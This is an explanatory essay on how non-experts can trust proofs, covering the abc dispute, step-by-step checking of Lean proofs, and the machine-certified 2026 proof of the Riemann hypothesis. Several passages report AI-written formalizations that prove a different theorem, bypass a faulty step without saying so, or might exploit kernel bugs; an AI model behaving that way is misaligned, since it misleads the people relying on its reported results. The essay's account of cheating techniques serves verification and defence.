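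Goldman thought a novice who can't follow the arguments might still learn something by noticing which expert answers the other's objections. This is little help with the abc dispute, because Mochizuki has answered at great length and each side insists that the other has missed the point. But a novice can assess some of the simpler arguments. For example, Fesenko suggested ignoring sceptics who had not put in two years of continuous study, as Woit recounts in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*. This rule would disqualify most critics whether or not they were right, because hardly anyone who finds what looks like a fatal error after a month will carry on for another 23.

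Agreement among experts looks more promising, since far more number theorists doubt the proof than defend it. But Goldman warns against simply counting the experts on each side. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. They would agree with him just as readily if he were wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. Another believer adds evidence only if, given what the first expert believes, she is still more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This requires her to use some judgment of her own, though she need not be completely independent.

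This reduces the weight of both camps' opinions. Many supporters learned the theory from Mochizuki or his close colleagues, and many doubters have read only Scholze and Stix's conclusion. Joshi and Project LANA provide better evidence, because they reject the 2018 objection in its original form and still find no complete proof in the papers. Both located the problem at Corollary 3.12, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the critics had already identified that step. However, LANA included Hoshi and could question Mochizuki, and it still could not supply the missing argument after more than a year of workshops.

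A novice can hardly choose between the two sides by their credentials. Scholze won a Fields Medal in 2018, and Mochizuki was already well known for proving a conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck in the 1990s. The novice might instead ask who is an expert on this particular subject, but the two sides disagree about that too. Nearly all experts on IUT support the proof, while most experts on the surrounding field doubt it.

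Personal interests may explain why someone would be slow to admit a mistake, but they don't show who made it. Mochizuki has decades of work invested in the theory. Scholze and Stix had less to lose in 2018, but being wrong would embarrass them now. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami announced a million-dollar prize for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential flaw in IUT, and he has since helped to fund Project LANA. Because his prize rewards critics, it is hard to accuse him of simply paying for a favourable verdict.

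Goldman found track records the most useful evidence, because a novice can sometimes check them herself. She can see whether a predicted eclipse happens even if she doesn't know how the astronomer predicted it. Mathematics rarely offers such a test, and both Mochizuki and Scholze have long records of correct work. Even someone with an excellent record can make a persistent error, as Voevodsky did with his false theorem about homotopy types.

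This evidence gives the novice good reason not to believe the abc conjecture on the strength of Mochizuki's papers. A proof is supposed to be transferable, and competent readers who tried hard, with Mochizuki's help, could not become convinced by considering its steps. She has weaker grounds for thinking that nobody can repair the argument, since only some of the critics hold that view. The dispute gives her no reason to think the conjecture is false.

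### What a formal proof would settle

If someone completed Mochizuki's argument in Lean, with a correct formal statement of the conjecture and without assuming any unproved results, the abc conjecture would be proved. People could still argue about whether the 2021 papers had proved it. If the formalizers had needed a substantial new idea to complete the proof, critics could say the gap was real, while supporters could say the idea was already implicit in the papers. Flyspeck left a similar question open, on a smaller scale, about the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture.

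A partial formalization can easily mislead. Suppose a Lean file assumes that the two measurements agree for some S and derives Corollary 3.12 from this. Lean would accept the derivation, but the file would not settle the disputed point. An outsider who hears that Lean has checked "the logic" of the last step therefore needs to know what the code assumes.

A failed attempt would settle even less, because the formalizers might have misunderstood the theory or run out of time or money. To refute the disputed step, someone would have to prove that no choice of S works. A counterexample to Corollary 3.12 would also be decisive, but there may not be one, because the corollary could be true even if Mochizuki's argument for it fails.

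The conjecture may also be settled another way. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague, working closely with the company's AI model Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and several other major results. He released 41 files without proofs, as Lausson (2026) reported in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »*. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) explains that where each proof should be, the files have the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that these were only statements, though he expected proofs to follow shortly.

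On Goldman's list, Alpöge's track record is the strongest evidence for the announcement, because Lean had certified his proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than three weeks earlier. But until the proofs are released, people who believe the result are relying on his word. Once Lean has checked them, accepting the conjecture will no longer depend on whom one trusts about Corollary 3.12. Whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012 will remain a separate question, though fewer people may want to spend years answering it.

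## What a non-expert can verify with a proof assistant

Anyone with a suitable computer can check a Lean proof without following the mathematics in it. The check has four steps:

1. Compile the project, with the command `lake build`.
2. List the axioms that the theorem depends on, with `#print axioms`.
3. Compare the theorem with a trusted statement, using a tool such as comparator.
4. Run the proof through several kernels that different people wrote.

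### Compiling the proof and listing its axioms

The download should be a whole project rather than a single file, because a project records which versions of Lean and Mathlib its author used. Lean has a new release every month, and old code can stop working. *The Footprint Moved*, on the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, reports that in November 2026, two of the 26 Lean files behind the site no longer compiled under the newest release.

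When Lean compiles a project, it expands the author's text into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the kernel. If the command finishes without errors, the kernel has accepted every theorem in the compiled files. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that a project can leave out the file with the main theorem, so the user should check that this file was compiled.

Compiling also runs programs that the author supplied, and a malicious one could delete the user's files. Kevin Buzzard therefore put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a closed-off part of his computer, before trying to compile it. The computer quickly ran out of memory, and he writes on Xena that he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

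A proof can compile and still be incomplete. Lean warns about a theorem whose proof contains the placeholder "sorry", but not about later theorems that rely on it. However, it records each "sorry" as an extra axiom, so the gap shows up in the list of axioms a theorem depends on. That list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion that Jason Rute (2025) started, Niels Voss says that some proofs in a paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, relied on a bug that inserted "sorry" without a warning. Listing the axioms would have exposed the gaps in these proofs.

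Any other extra axiom is suspicious, because one false axiom is enough to prove anything. Lean's reference manual gives a two-line proof that 2 = 5, whose first line assumes a false axiom.

### Comparing the statement and running more kernels

Lean lets authors change what its symbols mean. Someone could redefine addition or the natural numbers and then prove a statement that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the user starts with a "challenge" file that contains the correct statement, with "sorry" in place of a proof. The author's file is the "solution". Comparator then confirms that:

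- both files state the same theorem, including every definition that the statement uses;
- the proof depends only on axioms that the user allows;
- the kernel accepts the proof.

The checking tool compiles the author's code in a sandbox and exports the finished proof, so that the code cannot interfere with the checking. The check is reliable only if the user has not compiled the code beforehand, because malicious code could have altered the challenge file.

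The last step protects against bugs in the kernel. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through the official kernel and four others. Comparator has a similar option.

Lean's official guide recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. But the precaution takes little effort for a proof of ordinary size, and a user usually cannot tell how an AI system arrived at its code.

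### Tao's warning

In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that people would trust some Lean proofs far too much. The organizers of an experiment called First Proof were about to publish their solutions to ten research problems, and he expected many claims that AI had solved them too. He wrote that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence when people use Lean correctly, but that the supposed certificate could be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI system wrote the proof and no Lean expert supervised it.

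One reason he gave is that the proof might add axioms or rely on malicious metaprogramming. Metaprograms are programs that run while Lean compiles a file. They usually fill in routine parts of proofs, but someone can also use them to cheat. Voss recalls that in 2023 Jannis Limperg used one to "prove" a contradiction without any extra axiom appearing in the list. That trick gets past the first two steps of the check, which is one reason to run the finished proof through the kernel again, as comparator does.

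Tao's other reason was that the formal statement might contain a subtle error that lets someone prove it on a technicality. In such a statement mismatch, the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal theorem, so a valid formal proof proves the wrong thing. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formal version began "for every *prime* n that is even and greater than 2", it would be trivially true because no such number exists. If the same mistake were in the challenge file, the proof would pass all four steps.

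Tao thought this risk was greatest when an AI system also writes the formal statement. Comparator's documentation describes a similar problem with challenges that leave a blank for the proof's author to fill in. A challenge might ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if ___, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". The author could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the claim trivial. Comparator would accept this, so the answer still needs review by a person or some further check.

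### What the user still has to trust

Someone who completes all four steps doesn't need to trust the author of the proof. She still relies on the following:

| What has to be right | How it can fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | It says less than the theorem, or something different | Someone who knows both Lean and the subject reads it |
| The definitions it uses | A definition describes the wrong object | Mathlib's reviewed definitions, and proofs that the object has its known properties |
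| The kernel | A bug lets a false proof through | Several independent kernels, some with proofs of their own correctness |
| The compiler, the sandbox and the hardware | The checking program does not run as its authors wrote it, or someone tampers with it | Kernels in different programming languages, and a second machine |
| The axioms | They contradict each other, so that every statement has a proof | No axioms beyond the standard three |

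In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI, which the kernel had wrongly accepted. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The problem is still open. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on certain definitions, so it could accept a proof that relied on a contradiction.

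Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, the main independent kernel, because the version he used had an unrelated bug. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, someone could exploit the bug in Lean's kernel even against a user who ran comparator. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, and the latest version of nanoda already no longer had its bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical of storing complete proofs for a second check. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't start either.

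Two days later, De Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to search Lean's kernel for more bugs and had found several, all of which nanoda caught. This shows that a second kernel can help, but because the bugs came from a deliberate search, it doesn't show how often one stops a false proof in practice. The Collatz proof needed a different bug in each program, so its author had to build it around both.

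Extra kernels help less when they share code or ideas, just as extra referees help less when they share a blind spot. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Lean now includes two kernels with stronger protection. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and also proved that con-leche never accepts a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, so the argument is slightly circular. However, the known kernel bugs needed specially constructed input, so a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger one.

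Con-leche could still go wrong if Lean's compiler translated it incorrectly into machine instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, another programming language, and to help check that the translation follows the same method. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, and a hardware fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer on a second machine.

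Trail of Bits published a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited a disagreement between Lean's logic and its compiled code. If a program requested a tiny slice of a text at an extremely distant position, the correct result under the logic was an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because Lean allows a proof to take the result of a compiled calculation as an axiom, and the fake proof did this. A user who listed the proof's axioms would have seen this one in addition to Lean's three standard axioms.

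The largest proofs are hard to check this way. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments of this size. The strongest check may therefore be hardest to run on the proofs that people are least able to read.

Nobody can fully remove the last risk in the table, that the axioms contradict each other. Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But this risk is not much greater for Lean than for ordinary mathematics. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that standard set theory can be translated into a logic of the type Lean uses, and that a version of this logic can be translated back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. If Lean's logic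 turned out to be inconsistent, much of the mathematics done without Lean would probably be in doubt too.

### Reading the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem

A layperson can learn to check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Written out in full, it takes one line:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0, and each arrow means "implies". So the line means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if a, b and c are positive and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ.

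A reader can test her understanding of the theorem's statement by changing one condition at a time. If a can be 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and if n can be 2, then 3² + 4² = 5² is one. Either change makes the statement false, and so impossible to prove. The condition that c is positive is unnecessary, because a sum of two positive numbers is never 0.

If the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem said n ≥ 4 instead of n ≥ 3, it would still be true and provable, but it would leave out cubes. Only a reader who compared the statement with Fermat's claim would notice the omission.

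She also needs to know that the symbols have their usual meanings. Comparator can confirm that the author hasn't changed them, and thousands of people use the same definitions. Some of Lean's conventions surprise newcomers, such as 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers, but this statement doesn't use subtraction. Mathlib has its own version of the statement, which its maintainers have checked, so a reader who doesn't trust her own judgment can use that one in the challenge file.

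### Reading the statement of a modern theorem

Few recent theorems are this easy to state. In August 2026 Buzzard announced a dataset of 50 formal statements of theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in the 2020s. According to Xena Project's *The Annals Challenge*, they cover about 20% of the papers in the journal since 2020. Although the dataset contains no proofs, it took a team of postdoctoral researchers with their own grant, who had to write many new definitions and get them into Mathlib. The funder's page, Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, describes a goal of hundreds of statements from leading journals.

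Buzzard considers it a formidable challenge to get anywhere near 100%. One obstacle he mentions is that a paper's main theorem may be about the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold. To understand such a statement, a reader would have to work through several layers of definitions:

1. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point.
2. A symplectic manifold also has a rule that assigns a signed area to small two-dimensional patches and satisfies certain conditions.
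3. The basic objects of its Fukaya category are certain subspaces with half as many dimensions, on which this area is always zero.
4. To combine these objects, mathematicians count discs in the manifold that solve a particular differential equation.

Making each layer precise takes many more definitions. Stating the theorem might still take one line of Lean, but that line would contain a name such as `FukayaCategory`, and a layperson would have no way to tell whether the code behind the name described the right thing. A wrong sign in the fourth layer could change the meaning of the theorem, and the code would still compile.

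For some subjects, the formal definitions do not exist yet. *Accelerating mathematics*, another of Buzzard's posts, says that it would be an extremely long project just to define the automorphic representations at the centre of the Langlands program, a web of mostly unsolved conjectures in number theory. When people write such definitions, somebody has to check them. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

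Experts can test a definition as well as read it. If they can prove that the defined object has the properties mathematicians expect, the definition is more likely to be right. For example, if a definition gave a finite group the wrong number of elements, a test would quickly expose the error. But choosing good tests requires knowing the subject, so an expert still has to confirm the meaning of a theorem that uses the definition.

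### How often AI-written formalizations say something else

The largest body of evidence comes from OpenAI, which released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

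The mismatches don't show that 13% of the papers were wrong or that OpenAI misled anyone. Buzzard notes that the company never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and he suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. But a reader who saw a paper with Lean code attached could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result. The share of mismatches could also be higher than 13%, because nobody had systematically examined the remaining files.

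In Artificial Wasteland's own small test, six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved. More kernels would not have caught these overstatements. AI agents found them by reading, so the agents may have missed others.

The code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. An AI system whose only goal is to get Lean to accept a proof doesn't need to follow the written argument, and can bypass a faulty step without reporting it.

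Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate all mathematical writing faithfully, because none can resolve every ambiguity in it. In a precise sense, the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result covers all possible texts, so it is little help in estimating how often an AI system will mistranslate a typical paper. People can often work out what an author meant, although no general method exists for that either.

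As with the Kepler conjecture, a formal proof that uses a different argument from the written one still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument, which most mathematicians will read and reuse, is correct.

Cole (2026) reported in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* on 4 December that a group led by Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, had found inconsistencies across publications from OpenAI and Axiom Math and in an audit of 29 other AI-assisted proofs. Vechev said that the code for such proofs is very hard to read and that there are not enough human experts to check it. In response, his group built HumanLean, a system meant to produce formalizations that people can compare with the paper, partly by making assumptions and cited results visible.

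The group tested its approach on nine papers from various fields, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Even if the true mismatch rate were 13%, as in Buzzard's count, nine papers would show no mismatches about 28% of the time. Even when the code is readable, a reader still has to trust any cited result that the formalization assumes without proof.

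De Moura agreed that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but he questioned whether another AI tool is the solution. He was less worried about code whose proof differs from the paper's, since Lean has still checked the theorem. His view makes sense for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. Vechev's concern about readability matters more when the reader has to judge the statement herself, which she can't do if she can't read the definitions.

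### How far this frees the public from experts

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results verified by the proof assistant Lean, but he considers believing them on this basis "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that, from a sceptical standpoint, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is close to the sceptic's view that knowing a theorem requires understanding its proof.

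He is right that verification involves trust, but someone who runs the four checks trusts the statement and the tools rather than a referee's judgment about hundreds of steps. The same few tools check every Lean proof, so experts can focus their scrutiny on them, and a bug anyone finds is fixed for everyone. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, though for the Hodge conjecture the statement alone is longer than many papers.

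For Fermat's Last Theorem, a patient layperson no longer needs to rely on number theorists. She can read the statement herself, and she mainly has to trust logicians and programmers. For a theorem about Fukaya categories, she needs a specialist to tell her what the theorem means, but not to vouch for its proof. A suitable specialist may be hard to find, because the ideal checker knows both Lean and the subject well, and many fields may have hardly anyone who does. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow said that an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint. Elliot Glazer thought the best advice available to such a referee was probably to "consult a Lean expert".

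Most people will never run the check. Even with a powerful enough computer, few would spend an evening installing software to confirm something they already believe. They will hear that a proof passed, as people did with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so they will still be relying on testimony.

A report that a proof compiled, used three axioms and passed five kernels is still testimony, but about something simpler than a referee's expert opinion that the proof is correct. It describes what happened on a computer. Observing this takes no mathematical talent, and anyone with the files and a large enough machine can repeat the check. A false report would probably not last long, provided that at least a few people who don't depend on the author run the check.

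## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof certified by machine before it was understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Nobody had read it through, and Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

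### What the hypothesis states

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value when s is a complex number with real part above 1. Exactly one differentiable function extends it to all other complex numbers except 1. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

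The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number t, roughly one whole number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes lie below x. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. For one million, that limit is about 550. A single zero with real part above ½ would make the error exceed the limit for some larger x.

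Mathlib has had a one-line formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean for years. It means that if ζ(s) is 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ a conventional value at 1.

A reader of this line has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`, which is harder to read than the symbols in Fermat's Last Theorem. But Mathlib also contains proofs that its function equals Riemann's sum when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so these proofs are an unusually good test of the definition.

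### The release and the certification

Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that Alpöge released only the Lean code because he thought it would be inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. He wrote in his note that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

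The archive's 175,187 files contain proofs of five theorems, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis. The other four concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to ζ and describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. The statement corresponding to the Riemann hypothesis for these functions is one form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

On the day of its release, the claimed proof was "not yet an accepted proof" (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026), but outside mathematicians were already compiling it. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, posted his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC that day, and the five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel had rechecked every file by about 18:17. The independent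 kernel nanoda accepted the whole exported proof at 19:05, and con-leche accepted it at 21:19.

The checker lean4lean reached its step limit in five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one of its definitions. A newer version of con-leche did support that definition. Comparator was still running when Sutherland updated his page that evening.

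The Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement the next day. It answered the four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted on Xena eight days before the release:

| Buzzard's question | Answer on 21 November |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
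| Does the code prove that statement? | Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that it does |
| Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers all accepted it |

Con-leche and con-ron come with proofs of their own soundness. Breitner describes two worries that led to them. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving what it had been asked to prove. Others worried about Lean's logic, especially its treatment of a complicated kind of definition. Running more kernels gives little protection against a flaw in the logic, because they all implement the same logic. As de Moura explains, con-leche's soundness proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In other words, the definitions and theorems can be interpreted as true claims about ordinary sets, which is impossible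 for a contradiction.

Claude had a part in nearly every stage. It found much of the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran the checks for Sutherland through Anthropic's programming tool. Someone who distrusts Claude or Anthropic can rely on Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which other people developed. Sutherland published the exported proof so that anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the comparison.

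### An objection based on reading the code

A critic named Nielsen read down through the code from the main theorem and concluded that it proves nothing. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, examined the objection, the core of which runs as follows:

1. At one point the argument needs certain objects to satisfy a geometric condition.
2. The code defines this condition as `True`, so every object satisfies it.
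3. So the final theorem is an empty tautology.

Schiller compiled the archive, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, and confirmed that the proof passes through this empty condition. But that does not make the proof invalid. If someone proves that 5 = 2 + 3 and carries along a second fact that is trivially true, the second fact contributes nothing, but the proof is still valid. A trivial truth adds no new consequences, so an empty condition cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

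Schiller also traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the proof refers to directly or indirectly. The proof creates a certificate that the empty condition holds and passes it along, but Schiller found no place where the proof takes the certificate apart to use its contents. The audit did not cover Nielsen's other observations, and it was not meant to certify the whole proof.

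Nielsen's objection would have been reasonable against an informal proof. A referee who found that a geometric condition was empty would suspect the author had skipped the hard part. In Lean, a name such as "geometry" is only a label, and the kernel checks what follows from the definition behind it. But the names can still mislead people who read the code to find its ideas.

### How much of the argument mathematicians can explain

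*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three stages. Roughly, they are:

1. Find ranges of numbers x, starting as far out as one likes, in which a certain weighted sum over the primes never rises much above √x.
2. Show that a zero with real part above ½ would contradict this ceiling, so there are no such zeros.
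3. Use the symmetry of ζ. If s is a non-trivial zero, then so is 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would therefore have a partner with real part 0.7, which stage 2 rules out. The only real part left is ½.

Number theorists know the methods of the last two stages well. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling, which the proof does using theta lifts. Each theta lift turns one automorphic form into another. (Automorphic forms generalize the modular forms in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.) The proof links about √x of these lifts in a chain, or about a thousand when x is near one million.

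Explanations began to appear within a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which serves as the ceiling. But it only reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

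On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and, by Fukui's count, is about 150 times shorter than the original. A longer edition of 300,000 lines is meant to be easier to read. By the next day, six kernels had accepted the compact edition in Rubinstein's tests.

On 1 December, Jack Thorne explained the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a Cambridge lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work, but its abstract states that the necessary arithmetic bound is "not derived here".

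So after two weeks, mathematicians could explain why the hypothesis follows from the main estimate, but their explanations did not yet include a human-readable proof of the estimate. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### The Clay prize rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules set three main conditions:

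- the solution has appeared in a suitable publication;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

An archive on Alpöge's own website probably does not meet the first condition. If someone publishes a written proof in 2027, Clay could award the prize in 2029 at the earliest.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had already faced a similar case. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement*, dated 11 September 2026, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried".

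The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was much less effective. It said their principles remain valid and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

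The institute treats human understanding as part of general acceptance, although its rules don't list it as a separate condition. This hardly mattered in 2000, when Clay announced the prizes, because mathematicians would not have generally accepted a long proof that nobody understood. Now that they can accept one, the institute has to decide whether general acceptance requires understanding. Its decision to require it is reasonable for a prize it set up partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics, but doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

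### The comparison with the Poincaré conjecture

Before 2026, the Poincaré conjecture was the only Millennium problem anyone had solved. It concerns finite three-dimensional spaces with no edge. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space is a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending.

Grigori Perelman's three preprints of 2002 and 2003 total only 68 pages and leave out many details. He lectured on them in the United States in the spring of 2003 and answered questions. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott wrote detailed notes, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a paper of more than 300 pages, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book of more than 500. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but Perelman's own methods were enough to repair them. Perelman declined a Fields Medal in 2006 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium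 Prize in 2010.

Perelman's readers spent about three years checking his proof, and they came to understand it as they worked out why each step was right. In November 2026, a machine checked Alpöge's proof in a day without showing why it was true. Perelman's readers had to expand a very short argument, while the people now trying to understand Alpöge's proof have to shorten a very long one and cannot get all the answers from its author.

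The Poincaré case also suggests that Clay's publication rule is flexible. Perelman released only preprints, but the institute awarded him the prize after other people had published full accounts of his proof. Such an account could presumably satisfy the rule for the Riemann hypothesis too.

### Three other AI results of 2026

Mathematicians understood other AI results sooner after they were verified. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. Mathematicians came to accept the AI's proof in the traditional way, through checking by experts.

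Number theorists also worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker statement is that the real parts of all zeros of ζ are below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.95, a zero could have real part 0.9 but not 0.99. The statement now follows from the full hypothesis, which puts the limit at ½.

In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, and the hypothesis was that no method can avoid this exponential growth. The refutation came with a Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people understood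 the result almost as soon as Lean had verified it.

The differences between these cases probably come more from the mathematics than from AI. Torres (2026), in the digest *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Torres also reports that Terence Tao considers it an extreme case, since people can read some AI proofs but have only Lean code for Alpöge's. This one case therefore does not show that people cannot understand AI proofs, and the fact that the 3-SAT result got a simple proof within days is not a reason to expect one soon for the Riemann hypothesis.

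### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should want more from a proof than formal correctness. Applied to Alpöge's archive, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof has to give people reasons to believe a theorem that do not depend on anyone's word.
2. An argument can do this only if mathematicians can understand it and share it with each other.
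3. Mathematicians cannot understand Alpöge's 17 million lines.
4. So the archive is not a proof in the sense that mathematics needs.

The demand for reasons that do not depend on testimony is close to Kenny Easwaran's idea of transferability, and it is a good account of what sets proofs apart from other evidence. De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians have to trust each other in practice, but argue that someone could, in principle, check a proof alone.

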